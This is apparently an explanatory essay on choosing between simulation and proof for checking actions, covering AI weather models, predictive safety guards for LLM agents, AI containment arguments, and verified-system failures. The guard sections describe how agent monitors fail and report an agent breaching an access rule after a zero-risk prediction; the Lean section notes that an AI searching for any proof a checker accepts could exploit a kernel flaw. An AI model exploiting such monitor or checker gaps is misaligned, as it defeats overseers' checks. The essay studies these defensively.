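| Feature | ICON | Pangu, Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on CPUs | GraphCast, GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast growth at first | Yes | No | To varying degrees |
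| Growth where it is raining | Yes | No | No |
| Pattern unlike that of ordinary forecast uncertainty | Yes | No | Varies |
| Growth begins at the smallest scales | Yes | No | Partly, as noise |
| Growth mainly through air spreading out or converging | Yes | No | No |
| A limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast | 12 to 13 days | None | 15 to 17 days for GraphCast and NeuralGCM, unclear for the others |

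In the most detailed ICON simulation, the difference between forecasts, measured as the variance of the wind, grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. In Pangu and Aurora, the difference grew slowly from the start or shrank a little. If the atmosphere behaved as it does in these two models, people could forecast the weather as far ahead as they liked by measuring today's weather precisely enough.

GraphCast looked much more realistic on the first and last features, but this came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. Its differences were spread fairly evenly over the map and had nothing to do with rain. When Selz and Craig moved FourCastNet and NeuralGCM from GPUs to CPUs, the fast growth vanished, which wouldn't happen if it were a real property of the atmosphere.

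Low resolution doesn't explain the failure. The AI models produce smoother weather than ICON usually does, so Selz and Craig also ran ICON on an 80-kilometre grid, which made its weather about as smooth. ICON still reproduced all six features, at least roughly.

They attribute this to the training data. The AI models learned from estimates of past weather whose errors are about 1,000 times as large as the disturbances in the test, so the models could not learn from them what such a small disturbance does. A model that learns perfectly from these estimates should give nearly the same forecast from two nearly identical starts, because that keeps its average error low.

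Selz and Craig see no sign that this harms everyday forecasts, which start with much larger errors. After about two days, the differences grew at similar rates in all the models. But anyone who used Pangu to check whether an action affects the weather would conclude that it has almost no effect, and the physics says otherwise. (It's a test of one date with five forecasts per model, although the results are averages over the whole globe.)

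A simulator therefore needs testing before anyone relies on a result of "no effect". The tester can give it a small change whose consequences are known and see whether the simulator predicts them. It is also worth running the simulator on different hardware, since an effect that appears on some processors but not others is probably noise.

### Predictions as a guard for AI agents

Several research groups now use world models to check AI agents' actions before the agents take them. The world model is usually a language model that reads the task, the safety rules and the proposed action, and predicts what will go wrong. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps.

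They used two sets of tasks. One consists of office work such as filing reports and handling complaints, with rules about which tools and records the agent may use. The other consists of simulated household chores. Four language models acted as agents, and in the main tests each also made the predictions about its own actions. Zhao and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- The agent works without predictions.
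- The agent may ask for a prediction and is free to ignore it.
- A guard checks each eligible action, blocks it if the predicted risk is too high, and sends the agent back to revise it.

The table gives the results for the office tasks. Each cell shows the score for following the safety rules, then the score for completing the task, both out of 100.

| Agent | No predictions | Optional predictions | Enforced check |
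|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Optional predictions made two agents slightly safer and two slightly less safe. The enforced check made all four safer, by 3 to 10 points, but two of them completed noticeably less of their work. It also used 6.31 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) as working without predictions, and 3.15 times as many on the household tasks.

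The household results are less encouraging. With the enforced check, Gemini's share of safely completed tasks rose from 20% to 33%, but GLM's fell from 28% to 21%, and the other two models' shares changed by less than 2 points. Some of these changes may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the optional predictions on these tasks, yet its share was 5.5 points lower when they were available, so differences of that size are hard to interpret.

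On the office tasks, agents changed their next action after about 90% of the predictions they asked for, but the recorded rate of unsafe actions becoming safe was between 0 and 20%. Some agents treated a favourable prediction as permission. One agent recognised that filing a compliance report was irreversible and asked for a prediction first. The prediction was zero risk, so the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

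### How good the predictions were

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions on recordings of earlier runs, using seven models. The predictor received a run up to some point and predicted whether the next action, or a later one up to six steps ahead, would break a rule.

Accuracy is misleading here. If 5 actions out of 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses every risk. Recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor detects, is more useful. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first step while accuracy stayed about the same. But recall stayed fairly steady for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to simulate agents' surroundings, when it judged a later step without predicting the steps in between.

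Looking several steps ahead is difficult partly because it requires predicting what the agent will do next, as well as what its actions will cause. For a script, the first prediction is mostly unnecessary because the next command is already written down.

### Corrupted predictions

If a guard works because its predictions are informative, making them uninformative should make the agent less safe. Zhao and colleagues replaced the guard's explanations with irrelevant text, such as a statement that the workspace contains several folders. Qwen's safety score on the office tasks then rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM's safety score also rose and its completion score fell, but both scores fell for Gemini.

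This shows less than it seems to, because the irrelevant text replaced only the guard's explanation and advice. The guard kept its original judgement of whether the action was risky, so it could still block the right actions. For Qwen and GLM, a good explanation apparently helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish the job, while the block provided the safety.

Zhao and colleagues then reversed the judgements as well, so that the guard blocked actions it had predicted to be safe and allowed those it had predicted to be risky. Qwen's safety score rose again, to 90.1, but its completion score dropped to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

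In the last test, the guard ran each proposed action on a separate copy of the system and checked the result instead of predicting it. Gemini's safety score rose to 82.4, from 72.2 with predictions, and Gemini completed slightly more of its work. Qwen and GLM were about as safe as before. All three still broke rules because the guard tested only one action at a time and used only the checks that were available.

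A household example shows how a learned guard can fail. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked this and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the guard estimated the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, and allowed the action even though the strip was still live. A deterministic simulator would have given the same answer both times.

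### A guard for phone agents

Other researchers report clearer gains. In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a guard for agents that operate a mobile phone by tapping and typing. The guard first rejects openly harmful requests. Then, before each action, it uses the current screen to describe in words what the next screen will be, and labels the action safe or unsafe. If it labels the action unsafe, the task ends.

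Yu and colleagues tested it on 150 high-risk tasks and 100 low-risk ones. They report scores that combine several rates with different weights, and working back from those scores gives the rates themselves:

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed, without and with the guard | Low-risk tasks completed, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% |
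| Qwen3-VL | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% |

The guard prevented roughly two thirds of the dangerous completions. Yu and colleagues describe the loss of usability as minimal, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3.1 each lost about a quarter of the harmless tasks. That loss may be worth accepting if the phone can make bank transfers, but probably isn't if it can only set alarms.

The guard is a modest-sized model that takes about 1.7 seconds per action. Qwen3-VL's average time per task still fell slightly with the guard, from 3.49 to 3.35 minutes, because refused tasks end early.

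It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from predicting consequences. When Yu and colleagues replaced their specially trained guard model with the untrained Qwen3-VL, they still got more than 80% of the reduction in their main risk score. They didn't test a guard that judges each action without predicting the next screen.

These results agree with those of Zhao and colleagues more than the papers' titles suggest. In both papers, a guard that can block actions usually reduces violations but often makes the agent less useful. Neither paper gives much reason to treat a favourable prediction as proof that an action is harmless. People can also deliberately mislead a world model by tampering with its training data or observations.

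SeerGuard's own error rates give an idea of what a favourable verdict is worth. On a separate set of 102 unsafe and 102 safe phone recordings, its model caught 81 of the unsafe ones and missed 21, and it wrongly flagged 41 of the safe ones. Suppose the same rates held for an agent's proposed actions, and that one action in 100 was really unsafe. Among those that the guard passed, the share of unsafe actions would be

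(0.01 × 21/102) / (0.01 × 21/102 + 0.99 × 61/102) ≈ 0.35%

The guard would have reduced the risk from 1% to about 0.3% and wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless actions.

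## Choosing a method by what it costs

The compute a simulation needs depends mostly on how rare a failure the tester wants to rule out. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion runs takes 3 billion rollouts without a failure, whether the machine holds ten files or ten million.

The effort a proof takes depends on how hard the program is to reason about, which ranges from trivial to impossible. It doesn't depend on the failure rate, because a valid proof rules out every failure within the model.

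### What Rice's theorem rules out

The earlier argument that no leak checker can be right about every program also applies to almost any other question about what programs do. Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1951 that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can always determine correctly which kind an arbitrary program is. The theorem covers only behaviour, not a program's text, so a simple search can still check whether a script contains the letters `rm`.

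*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the same argument to harm. In this version, the program's last step harms people instead of leaking a secret, so a checker that always detected harm could tell whether any program finishes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a fully general AI is undecidable.

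That wording overstates the theorem. Rice's theorem means that every checker fails on some program, either by giving a wrong answer or by never answering, but it doesn't mean that some program defeats every checker. Python can express any computation, yet it is easy to prove that `print("hello")` deletes no files. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) is pessimistic about general guarantees but likewise says that the results he cites concern the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

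People can also design programs to be easy to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems from parts and operations that already have proofs. In one of its designs, a filter after the AI model replaces any output that fails a test with one that passes.

In the clean-up script, an AI model of any complexity could choose the folder to empty, and a few lines of code could then follow all links and stop unless the result is `/srv/app/build`. Nobody can predict which folder the model will choose, but the proof has to cover only those few lines if the model can affect the disk only through them and nothing changes the links between the check and the deletion.

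Alfonseca and colleagues answer that such restrictions are useless for containing a superintelligence, because it would take the state of the whole world as input and could run any program. Their objection is reasonable if the specification is "harms no human", since nobody knows how to write a filter that tests for that, but it doesn't apply to a specification about one folder. A more practical limit is that a filter judges one output at a time. Melo and colleagues point out that an AI model running in a loop, as agents do, can break a requirement even when each of its outputs meets it separately.

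Running an unknown program doesn't avoid the limits of Rice's theorem either. A test run can show that the program deletes the shared folder, but it can't show that the program never will, because the deletion could come after the test ends, even if the test lasts a year.

### Too many states to list

A real computer has a finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through every state, but in practice there are far too many. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible contents, or about 10^2466. Adding parts to a system multiplies the number of states, which is called the state explosion problem. Ten programs with 100 states each have 10^20 combined states, which would take about 3,200 years to list at a billion states a second.

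In 1992, published methods that listed states one by one could handle at most about 10^8 states. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, verified models with more than 10^20 by storing sets of states as compact diagrams. Suppose an alarm sounds if both switches in any pair are on. With 50 pairs, the switches have 2^100 possible settings, about 10^30. A diagram that checks the switches pair by pair needs only 100 checks, because the only thing that matters about earlier pairs is whether they have set off the alarm.

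The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of its questions. If the questions about the first switch of every pair all come before those about the second, the diagram has to keep track of all 50 answers, and it grows to more than a million billion questions. Burch and colleagues say that the diagrams don't always prevent an explosion.

A checker also has less to check when actions give the same result in either order. Ten independent deletions can happen in 3,628,800 different orders, but the checker needs to consider only one.

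The frame rule saves even more work. A one-terabyte disk has about 2^(8 trillion) possible contents, and a proof that the script touches only the build folder covers all of them without considering each one separately. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how much work a proof takes. It can be much harder to prove anything about a small program that scrambles its data than about a large one with a regular structure.

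### When running is the fastest way

Sometimes nobody can find out what a program does faster than by running it. Suppose someone claims to have a predictor that is always right and much faster than the programs it predicts. Write a program that runs the predictor on a copy of the program's own code for at most a million steps. If the predictor answers in that time, the program does the opposite of what it predicted. Otherwise the program stops and does nothing. A predictor that is right about this program must take more than a million steps, which is about as long as the program itself takes. (Melo and colleagues use a version without the time limit to show that no verifier works for every AI model.)

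A more ordinary case is a script that applies a cryptographic hash function a billion times in a row and deletes the shared folder if the final result is odd. The function scrambles its input in a way that is meant to leave no usable pattern, and there is no known shortcut to the final result. One rollout on a copy shows whether the script deletes the folder, but only for one starting value.

Reasoning can sometimes establish how long a program runs even when the run is too long to simulate. Alfonseca and colleagues describe tiny Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that follow a short table of rules. One with five states stops after 47,176,870 steps, which a laptop can run in moments. Another, with six states, takes more than 10^36534 steps. No computer could run that many, so the figure must have come from reasoning about patterns in the machine's behavior.

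Predicting the consequences of an action can also cost more than taking it, as it did for the office agents Zhao and colleagues tested.

### Running a whole range of states forward

Many methods fall between proof and simulation. They run a program or an equation forward as a simulator does, but start from a set of states instead of one.

Suppose an agent proposes new cooling settings for a server room that must never get hotter than 26 °C. With these settings, if the temperature is *T* now, a minute later it will be

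*T*′ = 0.9*T* + 2 + *w*

where *w* is a disturbance between −0.5 and 0.5, caused by doors opening and computers getting busier. The room starts somewhere between 18 and 22 °C.

A tester could run rollouts in which *w* is drawn uniformly at random from its range every minute. The temperature then settles around 20 with a standard deviation of about 0.66 and stays between 18 and 22 more than 99% of the time. A thousand rollouts of 100 minutes each would very probably never reach 24, but the worst case would still be unknown.

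Interval arithmetic gives the worst case in one line. If *T* is at most 25, then

*T*′ ≤ 0.9 × 25 + 2 + 0.5 = 25

The room starts below 25, so it never gets above 25, however long the cooling runs and whatever the disturbances do within their range.

If *w* can be as high as *m*, the same arithmetic gives a bound of 10 × (2 + *m*), so the temperature stays within the limit of 26 as long as *w* never exceeds 0.6. If a door jams open and holds *w* at 0.7, the temperature climbs towards 27. Rollouts that draw *w* uniformly between −0.7 and 0.7 each minute would almost certainly not show this, because *w* would hardly ever stay high for long.

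The proof doesn't say how often the room gets warm. Someone who wants to know the electricity bill should use the rollouts.

A person had to think of the number 25. A program can get close to it by running the whole starting range forward. After one minute the range is 17.7 to 22.3, and after two it is 17.43 to 22.57. In general the highest possible temperature after *n* minutes is 25 − 3 × 0.9^*n*:

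| Minutes | Highest possible temperature (°C) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22 |
| 1 | 22.30 |
| 10 | 23.95 |
| 11 | 24.06 |
| 50 | 24.98 |

Bounded model checking covers a fixed number of steps and either finds a violation or proves that there is none within those steps. A violation could still occur later. For example, if the limit were 24 instead of 26, a check covering ten minutes would pass and one covering eleven would fail.

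Abstract interpretation gets an answer that holds for all time by replacing exact values with rough descriptions, such as ranges. When a range keeps growing, the tool tries a larger one and checks whether values inside it stay there after one more step. The range from 15 to 25 passes this test, so the temperature can never leave it. The range from 10 to 30 also passes, but it is too wide to show that the temperature stays within the limit of 26, so a tool that stopped there would raise a false alarm.

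Ranges also don't record how quantities are related. Suppose the specification limits the temperature change to 2 degrees in a minute. A tool that uses only the fact that both *T* and *T*′ are between 15 and 25 has to allow for a change of 10 degrees. Substituting the equation gives *T*′ − *T* = −0.1*T* + 2 + *w*, which is between −1 and 1. Set-based methods for physical systems, usually called reachability analysis, often keep such relationships by using more complicated shapes than ranges, which takes longer.

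Symbolic execution, which SaSh used on the Steam script, keeps exact conditions for each path through a program. The number of paths doubles with each independent yes-or-no branch, so a script with 30 such branches has about a billion paths.

A recent method does something similar with probabilities. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, consider an agent that removes sensitive data from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends it to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is

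0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%

But they may not be independent. The tool might fail on the kind of data that the first file contains, and only when the second file is harmless. The chance of a leak could then be 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%. A guard that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop the email if it added the risks this way, but would let it through if it assumed independence.

Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of facts, and 50 facts have 2^50 combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues track only single facts and pairs, which takes 1,326 numbers. Their method never underestimates the worst case, but it can overestimate it and block a harmless action. The proof still depends on error rates measured by testing the tools, and it assumes that attackers can't change those rates.

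### Finding a proof and checking one

If each step of a proof allows ten possible moves, a 20-step proof is one of 10^20 possible sequences, but a proof checker has to confirm only 20 steps. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) recommends a checker of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. By contrast, a reviewer can confirm that a million simulated runs were clean only by repeating them or trusting whoever ran them.

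Finding proofs used to take so much skilled labour that it was impractical for most projects. The correctness proof of seL4, for example, took 25 person-years. AI has reduced this labour very quickly. The clearest case is Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected to need years to write it in a form a computer could check.

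Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude formalized a proof of the theorem between 7 and 17 August 2026 in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, and Claude agents wrote the rest. Dozens of agents produced about six billion tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Compiling and checking the finished proof from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores.

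Other recent projects saved less labour, but still a lot. In Move, a language for programs that handle digital assets, the borrow checker stops one part of a program from changing data that another part is still using. In *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions*, Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues (2026) proved that the rules behind a new version of this checker are sound, with an AI assistant doing much of the writing. The table's labour figures for this project come from slides by the developers of Lean. Those for the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how common primes are among large numbers, come from de Moura.

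| Proof | With AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days, dozens of agents | A five-year grant for a human-led project |
| Prime Number Theorem | 3 weeks, one mathematician and an AI agent | Over a year, dozens of people |
| Move borrow checker | 27 working days | 5 to 6 months, by estimate |

These comparisons are rough. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* compares the 11 days with the grant, but the grant pays for a more general library that people can read and reuse, and the project doesn't aim to finish the theorem during the grant period. In the Move project, people still had to supply the new ideas, for example in the proofs about function calls, which took two days.

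Formal proofs are also long. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof, and Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, says it is probably very large in that field. Claude's proof has 13 million lines, about 100,000 per page of Wiles's paper, though Claude also had to prove many results that Wiles could cite.

Long proofs need maintenance. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean, 26% of its proof files changed, and 19% needed individual repair. Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, a program may change every week, and each change can break its proof. The Lean developers say this brittleness held back an earlier generation of tools for verifying whole programs. Cheap AI labour helps here too, since most repairs are routine.

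Some proofs already took little effort, because a solver can do them without help if the specification fits into a simple enough logic. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Amazon runs such solvers a billion times a day to check who can access its customers' stored data.

### The specification still costs as much as before

Fermat's Last Theorem had a one-line specification that mathematicians had agreed on for centuries. Claude could have made mistakes in any of the 29,511 theorems along the way, and agents did catch several false statements, but such mistakes could not weaken the final result. Anthropic confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Lean's standard mathematical library.

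Software rarely has a specification as good as that. De Moura describes how Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original, for files under a gigabyte. The result is impressive and the guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it without compressing anything. The proof also covers only the Lean version, and most users run the C version.

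Specifications for actions in the world are even harder to write. There is no standard definition of "the clean-up did no harm", and even for one line of code, it took some thought to choose between comparing with the null action and forbidding writes outside a folder. An AI can prove that an action meets the wrong specification as easily as the right one. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the total effort goes into deciding what to prove and checking that the model matches the machine. For physical systems, this may already be most of the effort.

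The two methods also work well together. Cedar, Amazon's program for deciding who may do what in an application, has machine-checked proofs. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean* that Cedar also goes through about 100 million random tests a night before release. Tests can reveal a difference between the real program and the model that the proofs describe.

### Which method to try first

The table assumes that somebody has already written the specification.

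| Kind of action | Cheaper method | Sign that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A single change to files on a machine that can be copied | One rollout from the current state | The files change again before anyone applies the result |
| A script that will run on many machines | A proof, with its conditions built into the script as tests | The tests keep stopping the script on ordinary machines |
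| A controller that follows a known equation | Interval arithmetic or reachability analysis | The computed range breaks the limit, but deliberately bad disturbances don't |
| Access to data under a written policy | An automatic solver | The solver often runs out of time, or people keep overriding it |
| A long calculation with no known pattern | Running it in isolation | The run hasn't finished when the decision is due |
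| An action whose effects depend on people, markets or weather | Many rollouts | The predictions change with the simulator's settings, or real outcomes fall outside them |
| A frequent action that could cause a disaster | A proof, then tests of its assumptions | Measurements fall outside the range that the proof assumes |

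## Auditing a proof by looking at how verified systems have failed

An auditor doesn't need to read a machine-checked proof line by line. But the proof checker can't verify that the theorem covers the whole product, that it states what people want, or that the real machine behaves like the model. The checker may also have bugs. Verified systems have failed in all four ways, and the table shows what each failure would look like for the clean-up script.

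| Where to look | What may be wrong | Example in the clean-up script |
|---|---|---|
| Parts left unproved | The product contains code that no theorem covers | The scheduler that starts the script sets `BUILD_DIR` wrongly |
| Specification | The theorem promises less than people want | The script empties a build folder that the live website uses |
| Trusted base | Something the proof relies on misbehaves | `realpath` is missing, so the safety test passes when it shouldn't |
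| Proof checker | The checker accepts a false proof | The solver reports that no bad starting state exists when one does |

The proof checker is part of the trusted base, but it is worth auditing separately because a fault in it casts doubt on every proof it has accepted.

### Parts left unproved

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its optimising stages never change what a program does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it along with ten ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that end by printing a number calculated from their variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the printed numbers. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, usually one whose result differed from the majority's. Correct compilers can also produce different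 results for code whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so Csmith has to avoid writing such code.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert, a partly verified compiler, had six mistranslation bugs in its unverified front end, the stage that reads the C code. In one, the compiled program treated −1 as larger than a value that could only be 0 or 1, because CompCert had compared the two as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover conversions of this kind.

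Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which is part of the trusted base. One instruction has room for a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768. The model omitted this limit, so CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it, so no faulty program came out.

Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no bugs in the stages that rewrite a program to make it faster. All the other compilers they tested had bugs in those stages. This is good evidence because they designed Csmith to stress these stages, although the programs it generates don't use floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion.

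Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in programs that keep copies of data on several servers. The servers need a protocol for keeping the copies consistent when messages arrive late or never, and such protocols are hard to get right. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, covered IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with verified protocols. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

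| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The server erases its old saved data before it has written the new data, so a crash in between loses both |
| Specification | 2 | A test for errors can never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool reports success when the prover has crashed |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Several came from a mistaken assumption about the environment the servers ran in. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which may drop or repeat messages. When the network repeated an old update, the server applied it again and overwrote a newer value. IronFleet, which has the fewest unverified components, had no bugs of this kind.

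One of the 11 is harder to classify because it was in code generated from a verified program. When one Verdi server falls behind, another lists the missed requests with a function that calls itself once for each one. If the first server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed. The proof covered which list the function returns but not how much memory it needs.

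For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. The reports included 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing bug totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

An auditor can ask for a list of the source files that have no theorems, and start with the ones that handle the network, the disk or user input. In these three systems, the components with bugs typically had only a few hundred lines each. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these components that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

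### Specification

Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, receives no reply and sends the request again. The server should notice the repetition and add 1 only once. IronFleet did this correctly, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn off the check for repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correctness doesn't include handling repeated requests this way. They added a comment to the code saying so.

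Auditors can test any proof that comes with its code by disabling a feature they care about and running the proof again. If it still succeeds, the proof does not cover that feature. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that makes such changes at random and tried it on three IronFleet functions. To find a change that removed the protection and still passed, it needed an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third. The method is slow without guidance, so it helps to have someone who knows which features matter.

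A specification can also replace the property people want with one that is easier to write down. Hillel Wayne collects proofs of leftpad, a small function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. As he explains in Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), the proofs show that the result has the right number of characters, but people use the function to line text up on a screen. A Hebrew letter with three marks attached takes up one column but counts as four characters, so the function adds three characters too few. Correct alignment is much harder to specify, partly because it can depend on the font.

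The Wi-Fi case had more serious consequences. When a device joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to set up a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved that this handshake is secure, and others had proved the same about the method that then encrypts the data. But in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven found a way to decrypt traffic, which they called KRACK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), described the flaw as "pretty straightforward" and asked how it could have survived a formal proof for so many years.

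The failure occurred in a step that neither proof covered, the installation of the key. The device installs the key when it receives the third message, then numbers each packet it sends. The key and packet number together determine the keystream, a stream of bits that the device combines with the data. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it resends the third. Many devices then reinstalled the same key and restarted the numbering, so they used the same keystream for different data.

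A four-bit example shows why that is dangerous. Combining two strings of bits gives 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree.

| | First packet | Second packet |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1011 | 0110 |
| Keystream | 1100 | 1100 |
| Encrypted data | 0111 | 1010 |

An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted packets gets 1101, the same result as combining the two original packets, because the keystream cancels out. If the eavesdropper can guess the contents of one packet, which is often easy, they can work out the other.

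Both theorems were true. The handshake proof showed that the key stays secret, and it did. The proof for the encryption method assumed that packet numbers never repeat under one key, but nobody had proved that the handshake ensures this. A later formal model of WPA2 lets an attacker exploit repeated numbers. The model reproduces the attack without the repairs that Vanhoef and Piessens suggested, and researchers have proved that some of those repairs are enough to keep the keys secret.

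When a product comes with several proofs, the auditor should therefore list every condition that each proof assumes and look for what guarantees it. A condition that nothing guarantees could allow another flaw like KRACK.

### Trusted base

Lean-zip, the compression program that Claude wrote and verified in Lean, is useful here because somebody tested it heavily after it was proved correct. De Moura presented it with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had another Claude agent attack it, as he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

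Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up after reading that the code was proved correct. He also removed an optional link to the original C library, leaving only the code written in Lean. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered and malformed files and check for crashes. They ran the program 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib.

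They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find one in the Lean runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program uses. When allocating an array of *n* bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. A 64-bit number can't exceed 2^64 − 1, so if *n* is close to that limit, the sum wraps round to a small number. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes for data that may be far longer. This affected every version of Lean at the time, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan published.

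The other bug was in lean-zip's own code for opening ZIP archives, and no theorems had been proved about that code. An archive records the size of its contents, and the code used this figure without comparing it with the size of the file. A tiny archive with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the figure first.

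The theorem covers every file under a gigabyte, and the 106 million fuzzing runs tested a negligible share of those. But fuzzing exercised the real compiled program together with the runtime and the archive code, which the theorem does not cover.

The theorem doesn't explain the absence of memory errors, because it only covers getting the original file back. Lean already prevents most memory errors, and even the unverified archive code had none of its own. The run count doesn't give a failure rate, because fuzzers are designed to try strange files.

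An auditor checks the trusted base mainly by listing what is in it and testing each item. The list should include limits on memory and on the size of numbers, which caused both the Verdi crash and the runtime error. It should also include whatever the model leaves out, such as the processor caches that allowed seL4's timing leaks.

### Proof checker

Checking tools can fail in very simple ways. IronFleet's build tool read only the verifier's first message and ignored the second, which reported whether the prover had crashed. After a crash, any program passed, even one that asserted something false. Another tool reported that files were verified if the user interrupted it halfway. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving the tools a few claims known to be false, in the same setting that produces the final program, and confirming that they reject them, which takes minutes.

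The core of a proof checker is usually much more reliable. Wayne wrote in 2025 that people worry a lot about bugs in theorem provers, but that such bugs are far rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong. A series of flaws in Lean tested that claim in the summer of 2026.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in number theory. Lean accepted the proof although it was invalid. On 28 July, Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported the bug in Lean's kernel, its core checker. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, according to their postmortem, which skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length. The Lean Language Reference's notes for the repaired version, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, are dated the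 same day.

According to the developers, the kernel's code lacked a check, but Lean's underlying theory was sound. Ordinary proofs pass through another layer of Lean that would have caught the error. Only a program that runs inside Lean and sends definitions straight to the kernel could bypass that layer, so an honest mathematician would have been very unlikely to do so by accident. The flaw matters much more if whoever supplies the proof has a reason to cheat, or is an AI agent searching for anything the checker will accept.

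Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest, but this flaw affected comparator too. The forged proof also passed an older version of nanoda, a second checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another language. That version had a flaw unrelated to the kernel's, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week earlier.

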